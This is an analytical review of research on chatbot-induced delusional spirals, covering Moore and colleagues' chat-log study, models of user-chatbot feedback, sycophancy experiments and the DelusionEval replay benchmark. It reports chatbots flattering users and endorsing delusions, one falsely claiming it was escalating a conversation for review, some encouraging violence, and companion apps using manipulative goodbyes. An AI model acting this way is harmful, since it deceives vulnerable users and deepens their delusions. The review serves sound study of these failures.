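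The trials are also too small to reveal much about rare cases. If 0.15% of people develop a strong attachment, as OpenAI's estimate suggests, a trial of 981 ordinary users would include one or two of them, and a trial of 2,028 about three.

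## Chat logs from users who reported delusions

Moore and colleagues studied harms too rare for such trials by collecting chat logs from people who said a chatbot had harmed them. The 19 participants' logs, mostly from ChatGPT, contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The logs show in detail what users and chatbots wrote during delusional spirals, but they cannot show how common these spirals are, and they are weak evidence about what causes them.

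### How the team found its participants

The team recruited people through a survey, through journalists who had covered particular cases, and through a support group called the Human Line Project. They kept only logs that contained signs of delusion, so the presence of delusions in the dataset is a result of how they selected the logs.

Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, started the Human Line Project in March 2025. Patriquin (2025) reports in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* that a relative of Brisson's had come to believe he had developed a sentient, loving AI with ChatGPT, and ended up in a psychiatric hospital. Brisson sent questionnaires to more than 100 people who had posted about similar experiences, mostly on Reddit. Ten replied in the first week, and six of them described hospitalisations or deaths.

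The group still searches online forums for cases, and it puts people in touch with counsellors, lawyers, reporters and researchers. Its support group had around 200 members in January 2026, including friends and relatives of people affected (Michigan Public, 2026). It had documented over 240 cases by November 2025 and 414, from 31 countries, by May 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *“Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife”... Cases of ‘AI-Induced Delusions’ Spreading*. Because the group looks for cases, the total depends on its efforts and publicity as well as on how many people come to harm.

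This recruitment method probably affects which delusions appear in the logs. The Human Line questionnaire asks whether the person believes the AI is conscious or alive, and the group's best-known stories involve sentient chatbots or great discoveries. People with similar experiences are more likely to recognise themselves and come forward than, say, someone whom a chatbot convinced of a false medical theory. People who still believe in their discovery have no reason to report a delusion.

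In Harrison Dupré's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, Brisson says the study's findings match the cases his group has collected. This is weak confirmation, since many of the study's logs came through the same group.

### Three cases

One participant discussed physics with a chatbot and came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. The idea was based on the chatbot's incorrect explanation of the physics. When the participant decided to notify space agencies, the chatbot flattered them.

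Another participant began by asking for career advice. They later used the chatbot as their main place to think things through, and the conversations turned to spiritual life and romance. They eventually began planning a wedding with one of the characters the chatbot played.

A third participant believed that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide against it, and that they had to kill OpenAI employees. They also expressed love for the chatbot and believed that someone was watching them. They died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

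Nine of the 19 logs involve invented scientific theories and nine involve discussions of AI sentience, with some overlap. Several spirals began with ordinary uses such as brainstorming inventions or writing a screenplay. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports similar accounts from interviews with nine people who said they had been through a spiral. Their use often began with practical tasks and drifted towards emotional support or role play. The interviewees already considered the experience harmful, so the drift may have seemed clearer in hindsight than it was at the time.

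### What the 28 codes measure

The LLM annotator looked for 28 features, 18 in the chatbot's messages and 10 in the user's. These features cover sycophancy, personal bonds, delusions, mental health, and suicide or violence. The table shows some of the most important ones and how well the annotator agreed with the human majority on each, measured by kappa on only 20 test messages.

| Code | Average share of messages | Kappa |
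|---|---|---|
| **User's messages** | | |
| Endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 0.40 |
| Treats the chatbot as sentient | 20.6% | 0.42 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 0.60 |
| **Chatbot's messages** | | |
| Praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 0.50 |
| Gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 0.24 |
| Claims abilities it lacks | 36.7% | 0.25 |
| Restates what the user said | 36.3% | 0.36 |
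| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 0.49 |
| Claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 0.89 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 0.90 |

The rate for grand significance may be the least reliable of these. In the test, the annotator flagged 13 messages for it, and the human majority agreed on only four. People also disagreed with one another about this code, so a better annotator would solve only part of the problem.

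Moore and colleagues calculated each percentage by averaging the 19 participants' individual rates, so a person with 121,415 messages counts as much as one with 125. Pooling all the messages changes the results for some codes. Claims of sentience rise from 21.2% to roughly a quarter of chatbot messages, and romantic interest rises from 9.1% to more than a fifth. The chatbot's romantic messages must therefore be concentrated among the participants who wrote the most.

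The paper reports some results inconsistently. According to the text, restating the user's words is the most common form of sycophancy, but praise and encouragement are far more common in the table of frequencies. The text also gives both 19 and 15 as the number of participants who expressed romantic interest. In the table, 15 participants sent at least five such messages. That figure is safer because a single flagged message could easily be a mistake.

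The results that have attracted the most attention are that more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic and more than 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion. Both categories are broad, since a message counts if it matches any code in the group. Much of the sycophancy consists of praise and encouragement, including remarks as mild as "You're on the right track".

The delusion group includes mystical themes and false claims about the chatbot's abilities. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) gives an example of a false claim from Allan Brooks's chat log. When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions for weeks, he asked it to report the problem to OpenAI, and it falsely replied that it was escalating the conversation for review. A message like this could count towards the 45%, although neither side is expressing a delusion in the psychiatric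 sense.

Harrison Dupré overstates the result in writing that nearly half of all messages contained delusional ideas. The better figures are 15.5% of users' messages and 29.4% of chatbots' messages. Chatbot replies are often long, and a long message has more room for a delusional statement, so the higher chatbot figure does not show that the chatbots led users into their beliefs. The team examines that question with a separate model of the same logs.

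Without a comparison group, it is also hard to tell which of these rates are unusual. ChatGPT may praise people almost as often when they ask for help with a cover letter. Applying the same codes to ordinary conversations with the same model would show which features are specific to spirals. Moore and colleagues say that their codes describe what happened to these participants and cannot separate delusional logs from others.

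Among the chats where the model is known, 81% were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, and 11.8% were with GPT-5. The team still found sycophancy and delusions in the GPT-5 chats, but had too few of them to compare the two models.

### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

The annotator flagged 81 user messages for suicidal thoughts and 133 for violent thoughts. Two of the researchers read them all and confirmed 69 and 82, respectively. They then used the annotator's labels to see how the chatbot responded within the next three messages.

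According to the paper's text, the chatbot went on to encourage 17% of violent messages, but the paper's figure and the team's online summary give 33.3%. The higher number is probably correct, because the chatbot discouraged violence in almost exactly 17% of cases, and the text seems to give that share by mistake.

The percentages can also be turned back into counts. The team's estimate for each response is

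estimate = (s + a) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of user messages, s is the number followed by that response, and a is a small adjustment based on how common the response is overall. For rare responses such as these, a is close to zero. With n = 82, an estimate of 33.3% means that s is 28.

| Chatbot's response within three messages | After 69 suicidal messages | After 82 violent messages |
|---|---|---|
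| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 47 (66.2%) | 50 (59.6%) |
| Discouraged harm | 40 (56.4%) | 14 (16.7%) |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 7 (9.9%) | 28 (33.3%) |

One user message can appear in more than one row. Acknowledging the feelings behind suicidal thoughts can be helpful, so the first row is not a count of failures.

The researchers checked the users' messages by hand, but not all of the chatbot's replies. In the annotator's test, a majority of the human reviewers agreed with only three of its ten flags for facilitating violence and three of its ten for discouraging violence. A flag right after a violent message is more likely to be correct than one elsewhere in the log, but the true numbers could still be well below 28 and 14.

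The rates also depend on very few people. Only three participants wrote five or more suicidal messages, and only two wrote five or more violent ones. One person's long crisis could largely determine a rate, so the rates are a poor guide to how ChatGPT responds to people in general.

Some individual replies are alarming regardless of the overall rate. One participant believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her, then take revenge if he still wanted to.

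### Do romantic messages make conversations longer?

The study's best-known result about engagement is that romantic messages, from either side, go with continuations more than twice as long. For each code, Moore and colleagues fitted a regression across all the relevant messages:

log(R) = β₀ + β₁C + β₂f + ε

R is the number of messages left in the conversation, C is 1 if the current message has the code and 0 if it doesn't, f is the fraction of the conversation completed, and ε is the unexplained variation. e^β₁ is the ratio of the remaining length after messages with the code to the remaining length after messages without it, at the same relative position. For romantic interest, this ratio is above 2.

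This sounds like evidence that romance keeps people talking, but the method cannot show that. If a conversation has L messages in total, the number remaining is

R = L(1 − f), so log(R) = log(L) + log(1 − f)

Messages compared at the same relative position f have the same log(1 − f), so any difference in remaining length must come from L, the total length of the conversation. The regression mainly shows that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations.

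Suppose one conversation has 100 messages and no romance, while another has 1,000 messages and turns romantic at message 801. Nine tenths of the way through, the first has 10 messages left and the second has 100. The regression would associate romance with ten times as many remaining messages, even though the second conversation had already reached 800 messages without any. People may declare their love to a chatbot only after they have talked to it for a long time.

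The control for position is also imperfect. The regression assumes that log(R) changes linearly over the conversation, but log(1 − f) falls faster and faster towards the end. If romantic messages tend to come early or late, β₁ can include some of the effect of their position.

The regression also does not give each participant a separate baseline, so differences between people can distort its results. One participant's median conversation has 196 messages and another's has six. If the first participant is also more romantic, romance will appear to lengthen conversations. This is a serious possibility because romantic messages are concentrated among the heaviest writers. The team adjusted the margins of error to account for similarities between messages from the same person, but this does not remove the differences between people.

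Moore and colleagues suggest in their abstract that romance and claims of sentience could either promote heavy use or result from it. In their conclusion, however, they state that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations", which the regression does not establish. Harrison Dupré similarly reports that claims of sentience and intimacy doubled user engagement.

A better analysis would compare messages at the same absolute position. Among one person's conversations that reached message 50, researchers could check whether those with a romantic message at that point lasted longer. A user in a romantic mood might have stayed longer anyway, so only an experiment could show whether romantic messages prolong conversations. The experiment on companion apps' replies to goodbyes makes this effect plausible, since manipulative wording made people stay.

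The paper also reports that the chatbot is 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest in the three messages after the user does. This must be a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. More than a fifth of chatbot messages express romantic interest, so the team's formula for the chance of at least one in three gives about

1 − (1 − 0.21)³ ≈ 0.51

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises a probability of 51% to almost 90%. The probability itself can't be 7.4 times as high, because it would exceed 100%.

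Even this increase does not show that the chatbot is responding to the latest message. The baseline comes from all the logs, including many conversations with no romance. In a romantic role play, most messages on both sides are romantic, so almost any of them will be followed by another. Comparing each message with others in the same conversation would remove much of this effect.

### Spirals that run across conversations

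The chat logs come from 19 people, many of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages. The median conversation has only 14 messages, which suggests that a delusional spiral can span many conversations rather than a single enormous one. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) incorrectly describes the data as 19 conversations.

Fourteen participants supplied more than one conversation. For each of them, the longest conversation contains at most 19% of their messages, and for 11 it contains less than 10%. The most active participant exchanged 121,415 messages over 583 days in 984 conversations, the longest of which contains about 1% of those messages. Another exchanged 25,657 messages in 527 conversations with a median length of six messages.

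Conversations did not steadily grow longer either. For 12 of the 14, the longest one came in the first half of their history. In one case it was among the first 2% of conversations and had 5,067 messages.

Some participants tried to carry the relationship from one conversation to the next. They feared that a new session would erase "their" chatbot, so they invented rituals and coded messages to preserve its memory or check its identity. One asked the chatbot for a text that would maintain its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted the text into many conversations, revising it as they went. The chatbot told this user that the text had produced "emergent behavior". A short conversation that opens with such a text may continue an exchange of hundreds of earlier messages.

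Not all of the 4,761 conversations are part of a spiral, and the paper does not show how many are. People experiencing a delusion may still ask a chatbot for everyday things, such as a recipe, and these requests probably account for some of the short conversations that lower the median.

Another weakness of the regression on remaining length is that spirals can continue across conversations. If someone ends a conversation and resumes the discussion in a new one a minute later, the regression counts the first as finished. It measures how long a single conversation lasts, which can differ greatly from how long the person keeps talking. Anthropic's published Clio studies have a similar weakness because they also treat each conversation separately.

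### Missing diagnoses and outcomes

The logs came without diagnoses, so a log may show a user planning to contact a space agency but not whether the user had gone days without sleep, taken drugs or had a similar episode before.

Clinical reports can fill some of these gaps. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who used ChatGPT intensely while writing his master's thesis, then asked it for advice on personal matters. Over eight weeks, he developed severe mania and came to believe that his method of predicting the stock market would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced this belief.

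Doctors found no physical illness, drug use, or personal or family history of mental illness. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time. Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The case rules out several other explanations, but mania makes people more active and talkative, so some of his intense chatbot use could have been an early symptom.

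Hospitals also see different people from those who contact a support group. In *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, Dolan (2026) reports that 61% of the patients at one large medical centre with what clinicians called "AI psychosis" were having their first episode of psychosis. Nobody knows how many of the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied would have met the criteria for psychosis.

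## Whether the user or the chatbot drives a false belief

The logs that Moore and colleagues studied make it hard to tell whether the user or the chatbot was driving a delusion. The chatbot may have talked the user into a false belief, or it may have added detail to a belief that was already growing. Either way, the transcript would show the two agreeing on something untrue. A more sceptical chatbot would protect the user in the first case but might change little in the second.

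### A feedback loop or a delusion that would have grown anyway

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that users and chatbots amplify each other's false beliefs. The loop starts when a user voices a suspicion and the chatbot treats it as reasonable. The user grows more confident and states the suspicion more strongly. The model receives that stronger statement as input, so its next reply is likely to go further too. Dohnány and colleagues expect people with psychosis to be at greater risk because they tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence.

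To illustrate the idea, Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play a worker whose teammates had not invited them to lunch, while another copy played the chatbot. A third copy rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations of ten turns, paranoia on either side predicted paranoia in the other side's next message. The coefficient was 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot. This shows that GPT-4o-mini can produce such a loop when it plays both parts, though the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. They acknowledge that the simulation is not evidence about how people's beliefs change.

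On the rival account, the chatbot supplies the content of a delusion but does not cause the underlying illness. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have long built current technology into their delusions. In earlier decades, some patients believed that the radio or television was sending them messages, but this is not taken to mean that broadcasting made them ill. Clinicians also know that contradicting a delusion rarely cures it, so a chatbot that disagreed might have made no difference. But Carlbring and Andersson concede that a chatbot, unlike a radio, replies to the user, and that this may change the risk.

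"Folie à deux" is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. In the classic cases, someone with psychosis passes a delusion to a close companion without it. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that the comparison with chatbots is loose because a chatbot has no illness to pass on. The objection is fair, but the feedback loop requires only that the user's and the chatbot's messages affect each other.

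Both accounts may be right about different people. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) review a typology that distinguishes chatbots that bring on new symptoms from those that worsen existing ones. They consider it an open question whether chatbots create delusions in a new way. Individual cases seldom settle the matter. In the first published clinical case of new psychosis associated with a chatbot, the patient relapsed after going back to the chatbot but had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, so either change could explain the relapse.

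### How a sycophantic chatbot can mislead a rational user

One might think that only a careless or ill person could be drawn into such a loop. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this with a mathematical model of a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence. An ideal Bayesian holds each belief with a definite probability and updates it by Bayes' rule:

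new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the belief is true) / P(evidence if the belief is false)

In their example, the user is unsure whether vaccines are dangerous. In reality they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to their current belief. Someone who thinks it 70% likely that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
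2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, which the user does not see.
3. With probability π, the chatbot replies with whatever claim best supports the user's stated opinion, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates their belief, assuming that the reply was an honest random pick.

Chandra and colleagues assumed that a piece of evidence points towards danger with probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe. A reply that points towards danger therefore multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5, and a reply that points towards safety divides them by 1.5. If the user starts at even odds, their belief depends only on how many more replies have pointed towards danger than towards safety.

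| Surplus of replies pointing towards danger | User's belief that vaccines are dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 6 | 92% |
| 12 | 99% |

An honest chatbot would correct an early mistake, because 60% of its replies would point towards safety whatever the user said. A sycophantic one makes the replies depend on the user. If p is the user's current belief that vaccines are dangerous, the probability that the next reply supports this belief is

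πp + 0.4(1 − π)

When π is 0.5, this exceeds one half as soon as p exceeds 60%. One misleading reply takes the user to exactly 60%, and a second takes them above it. After that, replies are more likely to strengthen the false belief than to weaken it, and the imbalance grows as the belief gets stronger. The chatbot does not aim to convince the user of anything, and it can just as easily move them towards the truth if the early replies happen to support it.

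Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This hardly ever happened with an honest chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with a fully sycophantic one. Even at π = 0.1, it happened significantly more often than with the honest chatbot. Chatbots that made false claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled users, but less often than sycophantic ones at the same rate. This is evidence that the feedback itself does harm beyond that of false information.

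Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence helped but did not solve the problem, because the chatbot could still choose which true evidence to mention. In the example, at least one of the two pieces of evidence points towards danger 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so a chatbot that looks for such evidence can report it that often, compared with 40% if it picked a piece at random.

False certainty also became much rarer when the simulated user was warned that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how sycophantic it was. It was still more common than with an honest chatbot when the rate of sycophancy, π, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, the user noticed the constant flattery and stopped trusting the replies. A chatbot that flattered only with true statements was harder for the warned user to detect.

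### What the ideal user leaves out

The result proves that a sycophantic chatbot can produce false certainty without any fault in the user's reasoning, but it does not show that real spirals happen this way. An ideal Bayesian would give up the belief given enough contrary evidence, whereas a delusion, as psychiatrists define it, resists such evidence. The model therefore explains how someone might come to hold a false belief, but not why they would keep it after a friend or doctor shows them it is wrong.

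The user in the basic model is also oddly trusting, and treats every reply as independent evidence even if the chatbot has agreed 50 times in a row. They have no source but the chatbot, an omission that *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) criticises in existing models of spirals. They start undecided, and Chandra and colleagues found that users who start closer to the truth go wrong less often.

Chandra and colleagues describe the ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. I think this goes too far, because a stubborn person who ignores the chatbot or asks a pharmacist instead may resist it better than someone who adjusts their beliefs in response to everything it says.

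### How people respond to an agreeable chatbot

Experiments with people give mixed support to the model. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people often guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess and received another sequence that fitted the true rule.

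The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the chatbot. When the sequences were random, and therefore often broke the narrower rule, 29.5% of people found the true rule, compared with only 5.9% of those who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. The random assignment makes this good evidence that a chatbot's choice of examples can make people surer of a mistake. But the median session lasted about five minutes, and nobody had a personal stake in the rule.

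Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found the opposite of what the spiral model would suggest. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The choices of people with opposite leanings were still 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chatbot, although taking the chatbot's arguments at face value would have moved them further apart.

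A more sycophantic chatbot weakened this effect but did not leave people further apart than those who had no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect flattery and discount it on average, while still learning from the rest of the reply. Their participants behaved more like Chandra and colleagues' warned user than like the trusting one. People who used AI less than weekly benefited less, which fits the idea that people learn to discount flattery with experience.

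We can learn little from an average over 1,500 people about the few who might spiral into delusion, and a decision about investments is different from a belief that one has been chosen to save humanity. A chatbot instructed to persuade can also have a stronger effect. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory to a chatbot instructed to argue for it or against it, and found that chatbots could persuade people to believe the theory. These experiments show that chatbots can change beliefs, but not how much they did so in conversations that ended in delusion.

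### Four pathways in the chat logs

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) examined whether the user or the chatbot drives a false belief, using the logs of the same 19 people whom Moore and colleagues studied. They used only the labels for whether each message endorses a delusion, and measured how well earlier delusional messages predict later ones along four possible pathways: from chatbot to user, from user to chatbot, from the user's earlier messages to their later ones, and from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones.

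The model works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds, and adding 1 multiplies them by 2.7. With H for the human user and C for the chatbot, the two main equations are

log-odds(user's message t is delusional) = α_H + β_CH z_CH,t + β_HH z_HH,t

log-odds(chatbot's message t is delusional) = α_C + β_HC z_HC,t + β_CC z_CC,t

The subscripts give the source first and the target second, so CH is the pathway from chatbot to user. Each α is a baseline, each β is the strength of a pathway, and each z is the influence that has built up along it. The α and β values can differ between participants. For any pathway m, the influence changes from one message to the next according to

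z_m,t = e^(−λ_m) (z_m,t−1 + u_m,t)

Here u is the new impulse. For influence between the two sides, u is the number of delusional messages the other side has sent since the target's last message. For self-influence, u is 1 if the target's own last message was delusional and 0 otherwise. The influence starts at zero in every conversation and decays at the rate λ, so its half-life is ln(2)/λ, counted in the target's messages.

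The effect of a single delusional chatbot message on the user fades over the user's next few messages. If the chatbot sends another before the first effect has faded, the effects add up. A steady run of delusional messages can therefore have a large effect even if the effect of each one is small and brief.

### Strong effects that fade within a few messages

Mehta and colleagues have revised their paper, and one estimate changed greatly. The table gives both values where the versions differ. Its last two columns follow from the equations. They show how much a single delusional message adds to the log-odds that the next message it affects is delusional, and the total it adds across all later messages.

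| Pathway | Strength β | Half-life in turns | Added to the next message | Added to all later messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 or 2.57 | 0.46 or 0.47 | 1.25 or 0.59 | 1.6 or 0.8 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 or 1.27 | 0.81 or 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 or 1.24 | 2.52 or 2.54 | 0.95 | about 4 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | about 3 |

Mehta and colleagues conclude that users have a strong but brief influence on chatbots, while chatbots have a longer-lasting influence on users. With the higher estimate for the user's influence, the two become equal when

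5.68 e^(−1.51t) = 1.25 e^(−0.86t)

t = ln(5.68 / 1.25) / (1.51 − 0.86) ≈ 2.3

A user's message therefore affects the chatbot's next two messages more than a chatbot's message affects the user's next two. From the third message onwards, the chatbot's effect is larger. With the lower estimate, the curves cross at about 1.2 turns, so the chatbot's effect is larger by the second message.

The chatbot's direct influence on the user lasts longer than the user's influence on the chatbot, but it is still brief. It halves in less than one turn, and by the third message it adds only about 0.09 to the log-odds of a delusional message, which raises the odds by about 10%.

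The strength of the user's influence is also uncertain. In the version that estimates it at 2.57, the 95% confidence interval is −3.16 to 8.31, which includes both zero and the other version's estimate of 5.68. The text nevertheless describes all four pathways as significant. The equation also applies one round of decay before an impulse reaches any message, so the full β never affects a reply. With the lower estimate, a delusional message from the user and one from the chatbot have almost the same effect on the other side's next message (0.59 and 0.53).

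Self-influence is more consistent between versions and much more persistent. In the version with the lower estimate, an average participant's message has a baseline 5.4% chance of being delusional (log-odds of −2.87). The chance rises to 8.8% after one delusional reply from the chatbot. If every chatbot reply is delusional but none of the user's earlier messages were, it levels off at about 12%. It reaches about 74% when the user's messages are all delusional too.

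The same calculation for the chatbot gives a baseline of about 7%. After a long run of delusional messages from the chatbot, its next message has about an 81% chance of being delusional too, even if the user has written nothing delusional. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going once the user has started it.

The chatbot's influence on the user can stay high for much longer than its half-life suggests because repeated delusional replies renew it. In the logs, these replies tended to come in runs, so the influence remained correlated with its earlier level for eight messages. The chatbot's influence on itself remained correlated for 17 messages.

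### Whether the chatbot's messages matter at all

To test the rival account, Mehta and colleagues fitted a second model without the pathway from chatbot to user. In this version, users could affect chatbots and themselves, but chatbots could not affect users. They compared how probable each model made the actual labels:

χ² = −2 (log-likelihood without the pathway − log-likelihood with it)

The result was 2,988 in one version of the paper and 3,008 in the other. The pathway has three parameters, so the test has three degrees of freedom. Any result above 7.8 would then be significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

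The number is this large partly because the logs contain 180,921 user messages. Including the pathway raises the probability that the model assigns to each message's actual label by only about 0.8% on average. Chatbot messages clearly help predict what the user will write next, but they don't add much to what the user's own earlier messages already provide.

### Granger causality and its limits

This kind of test is named after the economist Clive Granger. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if adding its past to the other's own past improves predictions of the other's future. The test relies on causes coming before their effects, but many things that precede an event do not cause it. For example, a barometer's readings help to predict a storm because they fall before it arrives, but holding the needle in place would not prevent the storm.

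Causal conclusions require assuming causal sufficiency, which means that the data include every common cause of the things being studied. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) explains that a common cause missing from the data can create an apparent link between two series that do not affect each other. *VARX Granger Analysis* (2024) argues that Granger results are not serious evidence of causation unless the analysis starts with a well-justified causal model. Mehta and colleagues say their estimates are not definitive evidence of causal influence. They consider it unethical to run an experiment that tries to cause delusions.

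An illness such as mania could be a common cause of the chatbot's replies and the user's later messages. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient who talked to a chatbot at length to make sense of a psychedelic experience. The chatbot presented his symptoms as a spiritual awakening. Mania could make someone write in an excited, grandiose way that draws delusional replies, and also make their next message more delusional whatever the chatbot replied. The model's estimate of the chatbot's effect could then include an effect of the illness.

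The subject of the conversation can have the same effect. The model has a baseline for each participant, but not for each conversation. If someone discusses a delusional theory in one conversation and dinner in another, delusional messages will cluster in the first, and the model's estimates can wrongly count that clustering as influence. This also affects the estimate of the chatbot's influence on itself. A user who writes "continue" or "now write chapter two" has not endorsed anything, but the next reply will probably be as delusional as the last because the user asked for more of the same.

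Labelling errors may also create false links. The LLM annotator labels each message using the three before it as context, so a delusional reply from the chatbot may make an ambiguous answer from the user look delusional. When the researchers checked its labels, about a third of the user messages it flagged were not delusional according to most of the human annotators, and it missed a fifth of those that were. When it misses a delusional user message, the chatbot's reply may still reveal what the user believed. The reply would then help to predict the user's next message without having influenced it.

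Even if every message is labeled correctly, a chatbot that asks for more details about a user's theory will get more messages endorsing it, whether or not the user has become more convinced.

Other weaknesses may cause the estimates to miss some of the ways chatbots influence users. The model resets all influence to zero at the start of each conversation, even though some participants deliberately carried their delusions from one conversation to the next. It also leaves out any effect of praise that does not endorse a delusion.

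The team kept only logs that contained delusions, so the dataset leaves out people who received equally delusional replies and dismissed them. The chatbot's influence is therefore probably weaker on users in general than on these 19 people.

The chatbot's role in reinforcing a false belief is easier to test than the user's, because researchers can give a chatbot part of a real conversation and see how it replies without putting anyone at risk. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses this method.

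## Replaying real conversations to test the effect of length

In August 2026, Jared Moore and colleagues released *DelusionEval*, which uses the chat logs of people who had reported delusions. They give a model the exact beginning of a real conversation, up to one of the user's messages, and score the model's reply. They then discard that reply and run the next test on the original text, extended by the original chatbot's reply and the user's next message. A stretch of 20 messages gives about ten tests, and every model gets the same ones.

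Replaying real conversations, which some researchers call prefilling, isolates how a model responds to a given history. In ordinary logs, one chatbot may look worse than another because more of its users are troubled. A replay removes this difference by giving both chatbots the same messages from the same person.

In a replay, the user cannot react to the new model's replies, which limits what the test can show. Suppose a user claims to have found messages hidden in street signs, and the new model replies that it sees no evidence of this. The user might have argued, lost interest or switched to another chatbot. But in the next test, the user's message still responds to the original chatbot's enthusiastic reply, which the new model receives as if it were its own. A replay therefore cannot show whether a more sceptical answer would have stopped the spiral.

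Replays also put models into conversations that they might never have reached themselves. Anthropic, which uses the same method, compares it to steering a ship that is already moving. The results show how well a model recovers after another model has gone wrong, but they are little help in estimating how often it would go wrong itself in ordinary use.

### How the models compare

*DelusionEval* contains 589 histories from 18 people, with an average of about 19 messages per history. GPT-5.1 annotates replies for 16 of the chatbot behaviours that the team defined in its earlier study. For each behaviour, the team uses up to 50 histories in which the original chatbot displayed it. In the table below, delusional content combines four behaviours: endorsing a delusion, mystical themes, false claims of sentience and false claims about the chatbot's abilities.

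| Source of the replies | Delusional content | Endorses a delusion | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 85.4% | 28.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70.0% | 62.3% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 59.8% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 50.3% | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | 18.5% | 16.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 28% | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 1.2% | 70.0% |

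GPT-5.4 produced less delusional content than GPT-4o, by 34.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 41.6), and the difference stays above 33 points when any single participant is excluded. Most of GPT-5.4's remaining delusional content has mystical themes.

GPT-5.4 still made some striking mistakes. One user reminded the chatbot that they had promised to make it feel things. GPT-5.4 replied that the user had kept that promise, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini said that it had no feelings in the human sense.

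Newer models do not always produce less delusional content. GPT-4 Turbo came out before GPT-4o but produced less of it. Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before replying lowered its rate of delusional content by only 2.6 points, which is within the margin of error. The visible reasoning of Qwen3.5 suggests that reasoning can fail when a model treats a conversation as role play or creative writing and stays in character, as Qwen3.5 often did. When a user planned to travel the world telling people how the chatbot had come to life, Qwen wrote in its reasoning that it should not claim real sentience, but its reply called the journey the mission it was born for.

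### Why the original replies score worst

According to the table, GPT-4o produced far less delusional content when the team ran it again, although it had also written most of the original replies. Much of this drop probably comes from how the team chose the histories. The team looked for stretches in which the original chatbot had shown a behaviour unusually often, starting with the top tenth, so the original replies were bound to score badly.

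Suppose a chatbot endorses a delusion in half of its replies, at random. About 5% of stretches of ten replies will then contain eight or more endorsements by chance. A researcher who keeps only those stretches will find an average endorsement rate of 82% in the original replies. If the same chatbot answers the same messages again, the rate will return to 50%, because the excess was due to chance.

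Selection may not explain the whole drop, because the original and rerun chatbots may have differed. About a quarter of the original replies came from unknown models. The original chatbots may also have had memories of earlier conversations or a system prompt, meaning the company's instructions to the model before the user's first message. The team reran GPT-4o without either, using a November 2024 version that may differ from the one its participants used.

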